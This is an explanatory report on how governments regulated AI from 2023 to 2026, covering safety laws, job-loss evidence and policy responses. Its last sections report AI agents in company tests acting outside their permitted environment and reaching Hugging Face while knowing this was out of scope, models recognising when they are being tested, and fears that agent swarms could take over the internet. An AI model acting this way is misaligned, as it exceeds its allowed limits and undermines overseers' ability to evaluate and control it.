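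After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override of state laws and introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to a press release collected by Capitol Releases. The largest developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Department of Commerce. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), both sponsors mention catastrophic risk and innovation. The bill combines both motives, since the audits fit the fear of catastrophe and the single national standard fits the wish to help industry. A draft that senators were negotiating in September included stronger versions of both elements. It would override state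 laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. By then Democrats had won the Senate and were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, urged his party's leaders to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human help, in case they advanced "beyond our ability to control them". He also suggested audits and liability to address that risk. He warned that AI was eliminating entry-level jobs too, but suggested no specific remedy.

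### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, making China one of the first countries with binding rules written for chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration, which also censors the internet, published a draft in April and issued the final version in July with six other government bodies. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", prevent their services from producing illegal content, use lawfully obtained training data, and label AI-generated images and video. If a service could influence public opinion or help people organise, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm before offering the service to the public. More than 300 services had registered by spring 2025.

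The draft came less than five months after ChatGPT's release and was partly a reaction to it, but the policy was older. China had regulated the algorithms that recommend news and videos since March 2022. On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, officials adopted rules on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. Those rules required labels and checks on illegal content. ChatGPT gave the government a reason to extend its controls, but the government would probably have extended them anyway as chatbots spread.

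The Measures mention national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens, but not unemployment or people losing control of a machine. Censorship entirely explains the content rules. Chinese officials were worried about powerful AI in a different sense, since a chatbot could produce text that no Chinese newspaper would be allowed to print.

The changes between April and July show a second motive, which was to promote AI development. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version calls for effective steps to improve accuracy and drops the retraining deadline. It also exempts companies and universities that develop models without offering them to the public, and encourages work on chips and computing infrastructure. A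 government that mainly feared losing control of AI would be unlikely to have exempted laboratory development, because a dangerous model might escape before its release.

Chinese officials do sometimes consider loss of control. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and a September 2024 framework from one of its standards committees described AI that copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The framework's wording is blunter than anything in SB 53, but companies don't have to follow the framework.

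### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of it promotes the industry through a national plan, support for data centres and help for small firms. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, for example in health care, energy or recruitment, must manage risks, explain results where possible and keep a person in charge.

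One clause deals specifically with powerful models. It requires the developer of any system trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to monitor safety incidents. The clause doesn't specify which risks. The maximum fine for a company under the act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

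Planning for South Korea's AI act began long before ChatGPT. A member of the Assembly introduced the first of the bills behind it in July 2020, and a committee approved a combined version in February 2023. The computing threshold seems to have been added only in 2024, after Biden and the EU had adopted theirs and in the year that South Korea co-hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. Fear of powerful AI may have influenced the act indirectly, through these foreign rules and the summit. But a government that wants its companies to sell abroad also has reason to copy foreign rules, and ministers spoke much more about making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers than about catastrophe.

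Fear is an even less likely cause of South Korea's AI law because South Koreans are much less worried about AI than Americans, who still have no national AI law.

### Japan

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act sets up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to write a national AI plan. Companies must cooperate with official measures, and the government may investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise those responsible. The act imposes no fines, and the strongest pressure officials can apply is to publish what they find.

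Japan is unusual because its drafters gave public anxiety as a reason for the law. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill said that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about it. The experts who prepared the bill had cited a survey in which only 13% of Japanese thought existing laws were enough to make AI safe to use. On this evidence alone, Japan would look like the clearest case in the world of public fear leading to legislation.

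The act's requirements don't fit that conclusion. The act mentions that misuse could lead to crime, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright, but it contains no test for dangerous models and nothing for people who lose their jobs. The drafters saw public anxiety largely as an obstacle, because people who distrust AI are slow to use it, and hoped a law would reassure the public. Even without that anxiety, industrial policy would have produced a very similar act, though perhaps one that lacked the power to investigate.

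### How strong is the link in each case?

In the table, a strong link means that the duties pass all three tests of motive.

| Place | Law | Date | Named fear | Binding duties | Link to fear of powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposed 2021, applies from December 2027 | Harm to safety and basic rights | Tests, records, human oversight | Very weak, since the design predates ChatGPT |
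| EU | AI Act, systemic risk | Agreed December 2023, applies since August 2025 | Loss of control, among others | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | Strong |
| California | SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Weapons, cyberattacks, lack of human control | None, but would have required a shutdown switch | Strong for the bill, which never became law |
| California | SB 53 | In force January 2026 | The same, with evading control named outright | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | Strong |
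| New York | RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Catastrophic harm | Much the same as California's | Strong for the bill, weaker for the final wording |
| United States | Attempts to override state laws | 2025–2026, none passed by Congress | Falling behind China; catastrophic risk in the 2026 bills | None | Weak for the override, fairly strong for the proposed audits |
| China | Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Threats to national security and public order | Control content, pass assessments, register algorithms | Weak |
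| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | Unspecified safety risks | Labels, risk management, monitoring of very large models | Weak, except perhaps for the clause on very large models |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Passed May 2025 | Public anxiety, crime, data leaks | Cooperate with the government, without fines | Weak, although the drafters cited anxiety |

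## Has AI cost people their jobs, and what have governments done about it?

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young Americans in some office jobs, but by late 2026 it had not caused widespread unemployment. Governments have mostly responded by studying the problem. Members of Congress have introduced bills to collect data, fund training and extend benefits, but Congress does not appear to have passed any of them. China and the European Union rely largely on labour laws that are older than ChatGPT.

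### The missing young workers

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

They ranked occupations by exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups. They then compared the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers, with the number in the other three. Between ChatGPT's release and June 2026, the number of workers in this age range fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

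For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89 and the others with 110. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81).

That does not mean that 19 people were dismissed. In the example, the exposed group is 21 workers short of 110, but ten of those are jobs that employers never added. The other 11 workers may not have been dismissed either. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out was at least 27 by June 2026 and had left the age group, so the group shrinks when employers hire too few newcomers to replace those who age out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the decline came mostly from reduced hiring. After 2022, young people left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

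The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened, but only among young workers. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and just over half of them had exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

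### Is AI the cause?

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap. Their best evidence that it did is that employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations grew by about 10%, whereas a slump in accountancy or software should have hurt them too. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

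Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or use Claude for help. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks, but not where they mostly use it for help. A possible explanation for the fall is that AI is good at using knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, and worse at what people learn from years of practice.

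There are also good reasons to doubt that AI is the cause. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points when the economists allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. It was 8 points when they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, and a difference of that size could be due to chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be hurting graduates because they do the work it is good at, in which case adjusting for the share of graduates removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

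The 19% can also exaggerate the loss, because people who can't get an exposed job may take a less exposed one. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs would each have employed 1,000 young workers, but 50 would-be programmers work in shops instead. Exposed jobs then employ 950 and less exposed jobs 1,050, a gap of almost 10%, although just as many young people have jobs.

Lee Tucker, an economist at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern in different data. Tucker estimated that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell by 12.4%, and attributed up to a quarter of the fall to interest rates, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* Meng and Chen also point out that similar falls occurred during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before ChatGPT. Young people in these occupations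 evidently suffer whenever firms stop hiring, but the latest fall is unusual because it happened without a recession.

### Low unemployment and studies that find little

The American unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. It fell by 0.1 percentage points that month, mainly because people left the labour market, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. People count as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the rate can stay low while hiring is poor. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than as unemployment.

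If AI is costing people jobs, new graduates should be among the first affected. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because graduates' unemployment is always higher just after they leave college. It found no unusual rise. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but it was still not significantly higher than in earlier years.

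This is compatible with the Stanford result, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café does not count as unemployed. But it suggests that most of the young people whom software firms and call centres no longer hire are finding other work, though perhaps for less money.

To look for wider disruption, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Writing for Brookings, an American think tank, they reported "stability, rather than disruption". Yale's analysis of October 2026 again found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study in Denmark, in which Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey on chatbot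 use to official records and found no effect on workers' earnings or hours. The Danish study is strong evidence about people who have jobs, but it would largely miss people who weren't hired.

A finding of no effect is informative only if the study could have detected one. Employed Americans report that AI saves them 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, a company with 1,000 workers would have cut 14 to 22 jobs. Meng and Chen reran two American comparisons that had found no effect, including Yale's, and found that neither could rule out cuts on that scale. In their version of Yale's comparison, workers saved about 36 hours for every 100 hours they spent using AI, and the data were compatible with a loss of up to 39 hours of work, so employers could have turned all of the savings into job cuts without the comparison detecting it.

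The calculation assumes, among other things, that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure, and it does not show that any such cuts took place. But it means that people overstate the case when they cite these studies as proof that AI has cost no jobs.

### Why company announcements are weak evidence

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

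The count could be much too low, because it includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses jobs that disappear when firms stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which is how the gap in the Stanford data developed.

It could also be too high, because companies have reasons to blame AI. An executive who cuts staff because sales are falling, or because the firm hired too many people during the pandemic, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose investments in AI companies give him a reason to defend AI, called it a convenient scapegoat. He argued that until December 2025 it was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting.

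Some layoffs are related to AI even though AI has not taken over anyone's work. A company may dismiss people to pay for computer equipment. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job cuts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles".

Challenger's monthly figures show that the reasons employers give for job cuts can change sharply within months. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October. A few large companies can account for much of a single month's total, and employers had begun to blame the economy instead, so the drop doesn't mean that AI had become less able to do people's work.

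In June, Goldman's economists also estimated AI's effect without relying on what companies say, and put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. However, they estimate that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend. Those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and they are unlikely to help a graphic designer who has lost work to AI.

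The losses could still grow. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one worker in 11, and its research suggests that companies tend to save automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Goldman expects larger effects after 2027 (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find new work, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst.

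### Bills in Congress

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills, introduced between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026, that explicitly deal with AI's effects on jobs. They would mostly collect data and support training, through pilot projects, grants and tax credits for employers. At least three have sponsors from both parties:

- The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report every quarter on jobs lost to AI, new roles and retraining.
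- The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would improve the government's data and forecasts.
- The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission of lawmakers and industry leaders to report on subjects such as retraining, unemployment insurance and tax.

Three Senate Democrats proposed the Workforce of the Future Act, which would provide tens of millions of dollars for training, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology. The other two bills are the AI Workforce Training Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act.

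The proposed commission closely resembles the one President Johnson set up in 1964. It would publish projections within seven months and recommendations within 13, according to MeriTalk, another news site on government technology. Its members would also consider how to make the United States more competitive, so fear for jobs is not the only motive. Google supports it and several of the other bills, which is unsurprising because none of them would make AI more expensive to sell or use.

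The Clarity Act would depend on the same company explanations that make Goldman's count unreliable. If a firm adopts a chatbot and then does not replace five retirees, it is unclear whether the firm should report five jobs lost to AI. Print and Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* reports warnings that vague definitions could make the rules hard to enforce. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for common definitions at a Senate hearing on the PREPARE Act so that officials could "compare apples to apples", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI's Impact on US Workforce*.

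The most ambitious proposal came on 23 October 2026, when Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. Most unemployed Americans can now receive benefits for up to 26 weeks, depending on their state. The bill would set national minimum standards and allow 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). It would also create an allowance for people the present system excludes, such as gig workers, and "Transition Wages" to support people retraining after losing their jobs to new technology. Wyden separately proposed a tax on data centres.

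Wyden said "Americans feel the looming fear of AI job losses", but by the three tests of motive, fear of AI explains only part of the bill. Wyden and one of his co-sponsors, Michael Bennet, had proposed stronger unemployment insurance and a similar allowance in 2021, after the pandemic exposed gaps in the system. The Transition Wages provision best fits the fear of AI job losses. The 52 weeks of benefits would be available only if the unemployment rate more than doubled from today's level.

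When Blake wrote in October, the bill had little chance in a Republican Senate. The Democrats' victory in November improves its prospects there, but President Trump could still veto it.

### State rules and local votes

New York went further than Congress by asking employers about AI. State law already required larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 the state's labour department added a question to the form about whether automation, including AI, was a cause. In the first months, no company that filed a notice answered yes. Companies that readily credit AI when they talk to investors may be more cautious on a government form, so the answers may reflect employers' reluctance more than actual job losses.

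California passed a narrower but stronger law. Since January 2025, it has limited contracts that let a studio use a digital copy of a performer's voice or likeness in place of work the performer would have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable if it does not describe the intended uses reasonably clearly and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Lawmakers wrote the law after the 2023 Hollywood strikes, in which AI was a major issue, and it describes the replacement that actors feared. The law passes all three tests but covers few workers. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a much broader bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss people.

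Some voters have acted against data centres instead. Cameron reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures involving them in 2026 went against development. He says fear for jobs partly fuels opposition to AI, but the centres' use of electricity and water explains these votes at least as well. Blocking a data centre will not protect office jobs from software that runs elsewhere, though it will prevent some of the construction work that Goldman counts.

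### Britain's scenarios for 2030

In the summer of 2026 the British government's Office for Science published scenarios for AI in 2030. *What's Plan B?* (Freedman, 2026) describes one called the "transformation economy", in which only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs, many of them for lower pay, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Freedman's own estimate, not the government's, is that youth unemployment could then reach 30% to 40%. The scenarios are planning tools for officials rather than forecasts, and they don't commit the government to helping anyone.

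Liz Kendall, a former cabinet minister responsible for AI, argued in early December that Britain was unprepared for AI's social and economic effects. She wrote that public debate had understandably focused on existential risk, but that the effect on jobs was arguably "the more immediate and pressing concern". She pointed to a recent report on youth unemployment in which Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, assumed there would be plenty of jobs for young people. Milburn acknowledged that AI could have a big impact but offered no alternative plan.

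### China, South Korea and the EU

Outside the United States and Britain, most binding protection comes from general labour law. In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan told officials to assess the risks to employment and favour uses of AI that create jobs, but it placed no specific duty on employers.

Chinese labour law has had more effect. In December 2025 the authorities in Beijing publicised the case of a man whose employer had automated his work collecting map data and then dismissed him. The law, which dates from 2008, allows dismissal when circumstances change so much that a contract can no longer be carried out. Arbitrators ruled that this did not apply, because adopting AI was the company's own choice. The ruling is a guide for similar cases and does not ban replacing people with AI.

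South Korea amended its trade union law in 2025, and since March 2026 unions have been able to strike lawfully over more management decisions that affect working conditions. This could help workers resist replacement by robots or AI, but the campaign for the change was mainly about subcontracted workers and companies that sued strikers for damages.

In the EU, employers must consult workers' representatives before mass redundancies, whatever the cause. An EU fund can help pay for retraining after large layoffs, and its rules have explicitly covered automation since 2021. A 2024 directive bars delivery and taxi platforms from dismissing workers by algorithm alone, but it does not protect them from losing work to AI. The Commission proposed it in December 2021, before ChatGPT.

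| Place | Measure | Status | Written in response to fear of AI taking jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Six bills on data, training and a commission | Bills | Largely |
| United States | Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Bill | Partly |
| New York | Question about AI on layoff notices | In use since March 2025 under an older law | Yes |
| California | Limits on digital copies of performers | Law since January 2025 | Yes |
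| Britain | Scenarios for 2030 | Planning document | Partly |
| China | Job-risk assessments in the State Council's AI plan | Government policy, not a law | Partly |
| China | Limits on dismissal | Law since 2008, applied to AI in 2025 | No |
| South Korea | Wider right to strike | Law in force since March 2026 | No |
| EU | Limits on dismissal by algorithm on platforms | Directive of 2024 | No |

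### Why has the more widespread fear produced fewer rules?

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than think it is likely to end humanity. Yet California, New York and the EU have passed binding rules about losing control of AI, and none has passed a general restriction on employers replacing workers with it.

Uncertain evidence is part of the explanation. Brookings lists over-hiring during the pandemic, tariffs and remote work among the other possible reasons employment has differed between occupations. A government that spends heavily on the wrong workers wastes money it may need later. The evidence that people will lose control of AI is even more uncertain, but California acted anyway. The difference is that a government can raise unemployment benefits after jobs disappear, whereas it may be unable to recover from losing control of a powerful system.

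Some researchers oppose waiting for certainty, even on jobs. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers now, and SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) likewise argues that the country cannot wait. They have a point, because training schemes and benefit systems take years to build. If the past is a guide, however, Congress will wait for unemployment to rise. It passed a retraining law in 1962, the year after the unemployment rate reached 7.1%.

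Competition between states explains why governments have not slowed automation. Ricardo saw this competition as the danger in discouraging machinery. It does not explain the lack of help for workers, though, because extending an unemployed clerk's benefits from 26 weeks to 52 does not stop her former employer from using AI.

Existing welfare systems explain the lack of special laws for workers who lose jobs to AI better in Europe than in America. A German or French worker who loses a job to AI is entitled to the same benefits as anyone else who becomes unemployed, so a special law may seem unnecessary. If welfare were the only explanation, the United States, where support is weaker, should have passed more of these laws than Europe. American lawmakers have proposed many bills but have not created a new national programme.

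Cost and the number of people affected probably matter more. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of very large companies, which mainly have to write plans and reports. A law on replacing workers would apply to almost every employer, and generous support for the unemployed would be expensive. Congress has mostly proposed studies and data collection, which are the cheapest measures.

It is also hard to decide who should qualify. From 1962 the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Officials had to establish that trade had caused the job losses, which excluded many people who needed help just as badly. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Wyden's Transition Wages would face the same difficulty, because it is harder to trace a lost job to software than to a factory that has moved abroad.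 Longer benefits for all unemployed people would avoid the problem but cost more.

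## Why did governments take up the fear of losing control in 2026?

Governments took up the fear of losing control of AI in 2026 mainly because AI companies disclosed that their systems had acted outside the limits of a test, and the heads of those companies then asked for a slower pace. Britain responded with money and a cabinet committee, and the White House responded with voluntary commitments. By early December, neither Britain nor the United States had passed a national law to prevent a loss of control.

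### The call to prohibit superintelligence

A year earlier, famous people had taken up the same fear, but no government had. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the pause letter of 2023, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the public clearly supported building it.

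*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else, including the AI researchers Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. More than 50,000 people eventually signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

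The pause letter had asked companies to immediately pause work for six months. The new call concerned systems that did not exist yet, and it set conditions for lifting the prohibition instead of an end date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a fair description if somebody can work out how to make a superintelligence safe, but otherwise the prohibition would be permanent. The signatories also did not say how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support.

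The institute published a poll alongside the call. The poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing "unregulated development". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This doesn't follow, because a person can want some regulation, or have no opinion, without objecting to the race.

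No government adopted the prohibition. Its supporters were warning about a future machine, and a minister could still treat that as a prediction.

### The warnings of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their permitted environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Anthropic reported a similar incident, the two announcements came about a week apart, and both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In 2016, officials could say that dangerous AI was decades away, but that answer was less convincing after the developers themselves had reported a problem with existing systems.

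On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

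Researchers had resigned from AI companies over safety before, but the reply from inside Anthropic was more unusual. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet.

Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the OpenAI incident could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions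 of dollars of damage.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have, and asked other companies to do so too. He wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of the most capable models and let the government block unsafe ones. She also wanted to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

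Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed, and Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) also quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who saw the essay as an attempt to concentrate power in Anthropic.

Amodei's request was milder than the prohibition proposed in October 2025, yet politicians reacted to it within days. The most likely reasons are the incidents and the fact that the people asking for limits would themselves have to obey them. But AI had also improved a great deal in those eleven months, and an American election was seven weeks away, both of which may also have contributed.

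### Washington

President Trump rejected the alarm. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrails AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration had introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, but its terms were unclear and people in the industry doubted it would have much force, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

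Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that the United States would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He preferred to invite the heads of AI companies to a meeting. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, disagreed and wanted a special session on AI.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that Congress must act if Trump did not. He demanded a classified briefing on the testing of the most capable models, China's access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Only the first has much to do with losing control. The other two are familiar national security questions, which a senator could raise without believing that AI might escape human control.

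Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, went furthest. The day after Coxon's posts, he said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His proposal included the central demand of the October 2025 call, but most Democrats wanted narrower measures such as stricter safety reviews.

A bipartisan House bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. One of its sponsors was Ted Lieu, who introduced the ChatGPT-written resolution in January 2023. The bill matches the fear of losing control almost exactly, and neither privacy nor competition with China explains it.

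However, a "kill switch" works only if somebody notices in time that a system needs stopping, which was Norbert Wiener's objection in 1960. It also works only on computers that the developer controls, so it would not stop agents that had spread across other people's machines, the danger Amodei described.

None of these bills passed in the four working days the House had left before its members went home to campaign. By late November, after Democrats had won the Senate, Congress had still not enacted a national safety law for powerful AI. Any bill not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new Congress begins, will lapse.

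### The hearing of 30 September

On 30 September a Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing about AI agents. Its chairman was Josh Hawley, the Republican who had questioned Altman in 2023. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction, but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents. Senator Blumenthal had similarly turned a warning about extinction into a question about jobs in 2023.

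That made the fear easier to legislate on, because hacking has identifiable victims and is already a crime. But it is hard to decide whom to punish when an AI agent does the hacking, because the agent can't go to prison and the company that built it may not have intended the break-in. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents were responsible for hacking.

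Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting people sue a developer for losses from an AI agent's cyberattack. For deaths and serious injuries he proposed strict liability, so victims would not have to prove the company had been careless. This gives companies a reason to be careful, but it applies only after the harm is done. It would be of little use against a catastrophe that left the company unable to pay or the courts unable to function.

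Other witnesses wanted rules that apply earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, said that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A test just before release may therefore reveal little. He asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers work inside a company throughout development with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised much the same in September, though they could withdraw those promises.

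Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, a small research organisation, gave an example of why access matters in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said there had been several incidents at OpenAI, but that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had been free to investigate only one of them, with six days on the company's premises.

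Kokotajlo also suggested slowing AI development by reducing the share of computing power that companies use for research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for AI research and development. Cutting that share to 10% would reduce their computing power for research by four fifths and leave more for customers and safety work. He thought there was about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. He said Amodei, Altman and Musk had all agreed to "pace the frontier" but had not yet done so in any meaningful way. He proposed judging them by whether progress towards automated research slowed.

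The heads of leading AI companies were at the White House the same day, and several signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a voluntary testing scheme that no court can enforce. Trump had therefore accepted a kind of guardrail two weeks after dismissing the idea.

Hawley was angry that the companies were also asking for an exemption from antitrust law. That law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so companies that slowed down together might break it. But an exemption could also let a few large companies agree to keep smaller ones out. Hawley refused the exemption and said the companies should not write their own rules.

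### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Glyn Moody had objected to describing AI agents as "rogue". His Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) called the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that was good for headlines but likely to obscure important issues.

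One such issue is responsibility. People blame a rogue soldier first because he disobeyed his commanders. An AI agent does not choose its training, its task or the computer it runs on. If its makers failed to contain it, "our containment failed" is more accurate than "it rebelled", and makes clearer who could have prevented the failure.

Kokotajlo's testimony contains an answer to Moody, although he was not replying to him. He said that the systems in the OpenAI incident "knew that what they were doing was out of scope" and did it anyway. They had also gone through training meant to make them behave as intended, and had scored reasonably well on tests of that behavior. By contrast, a payroll program with an ordinary software fault pays someone twice because of a mistake in its instructions, and it doesn't look for another way to do so once a programmer has corrected them.

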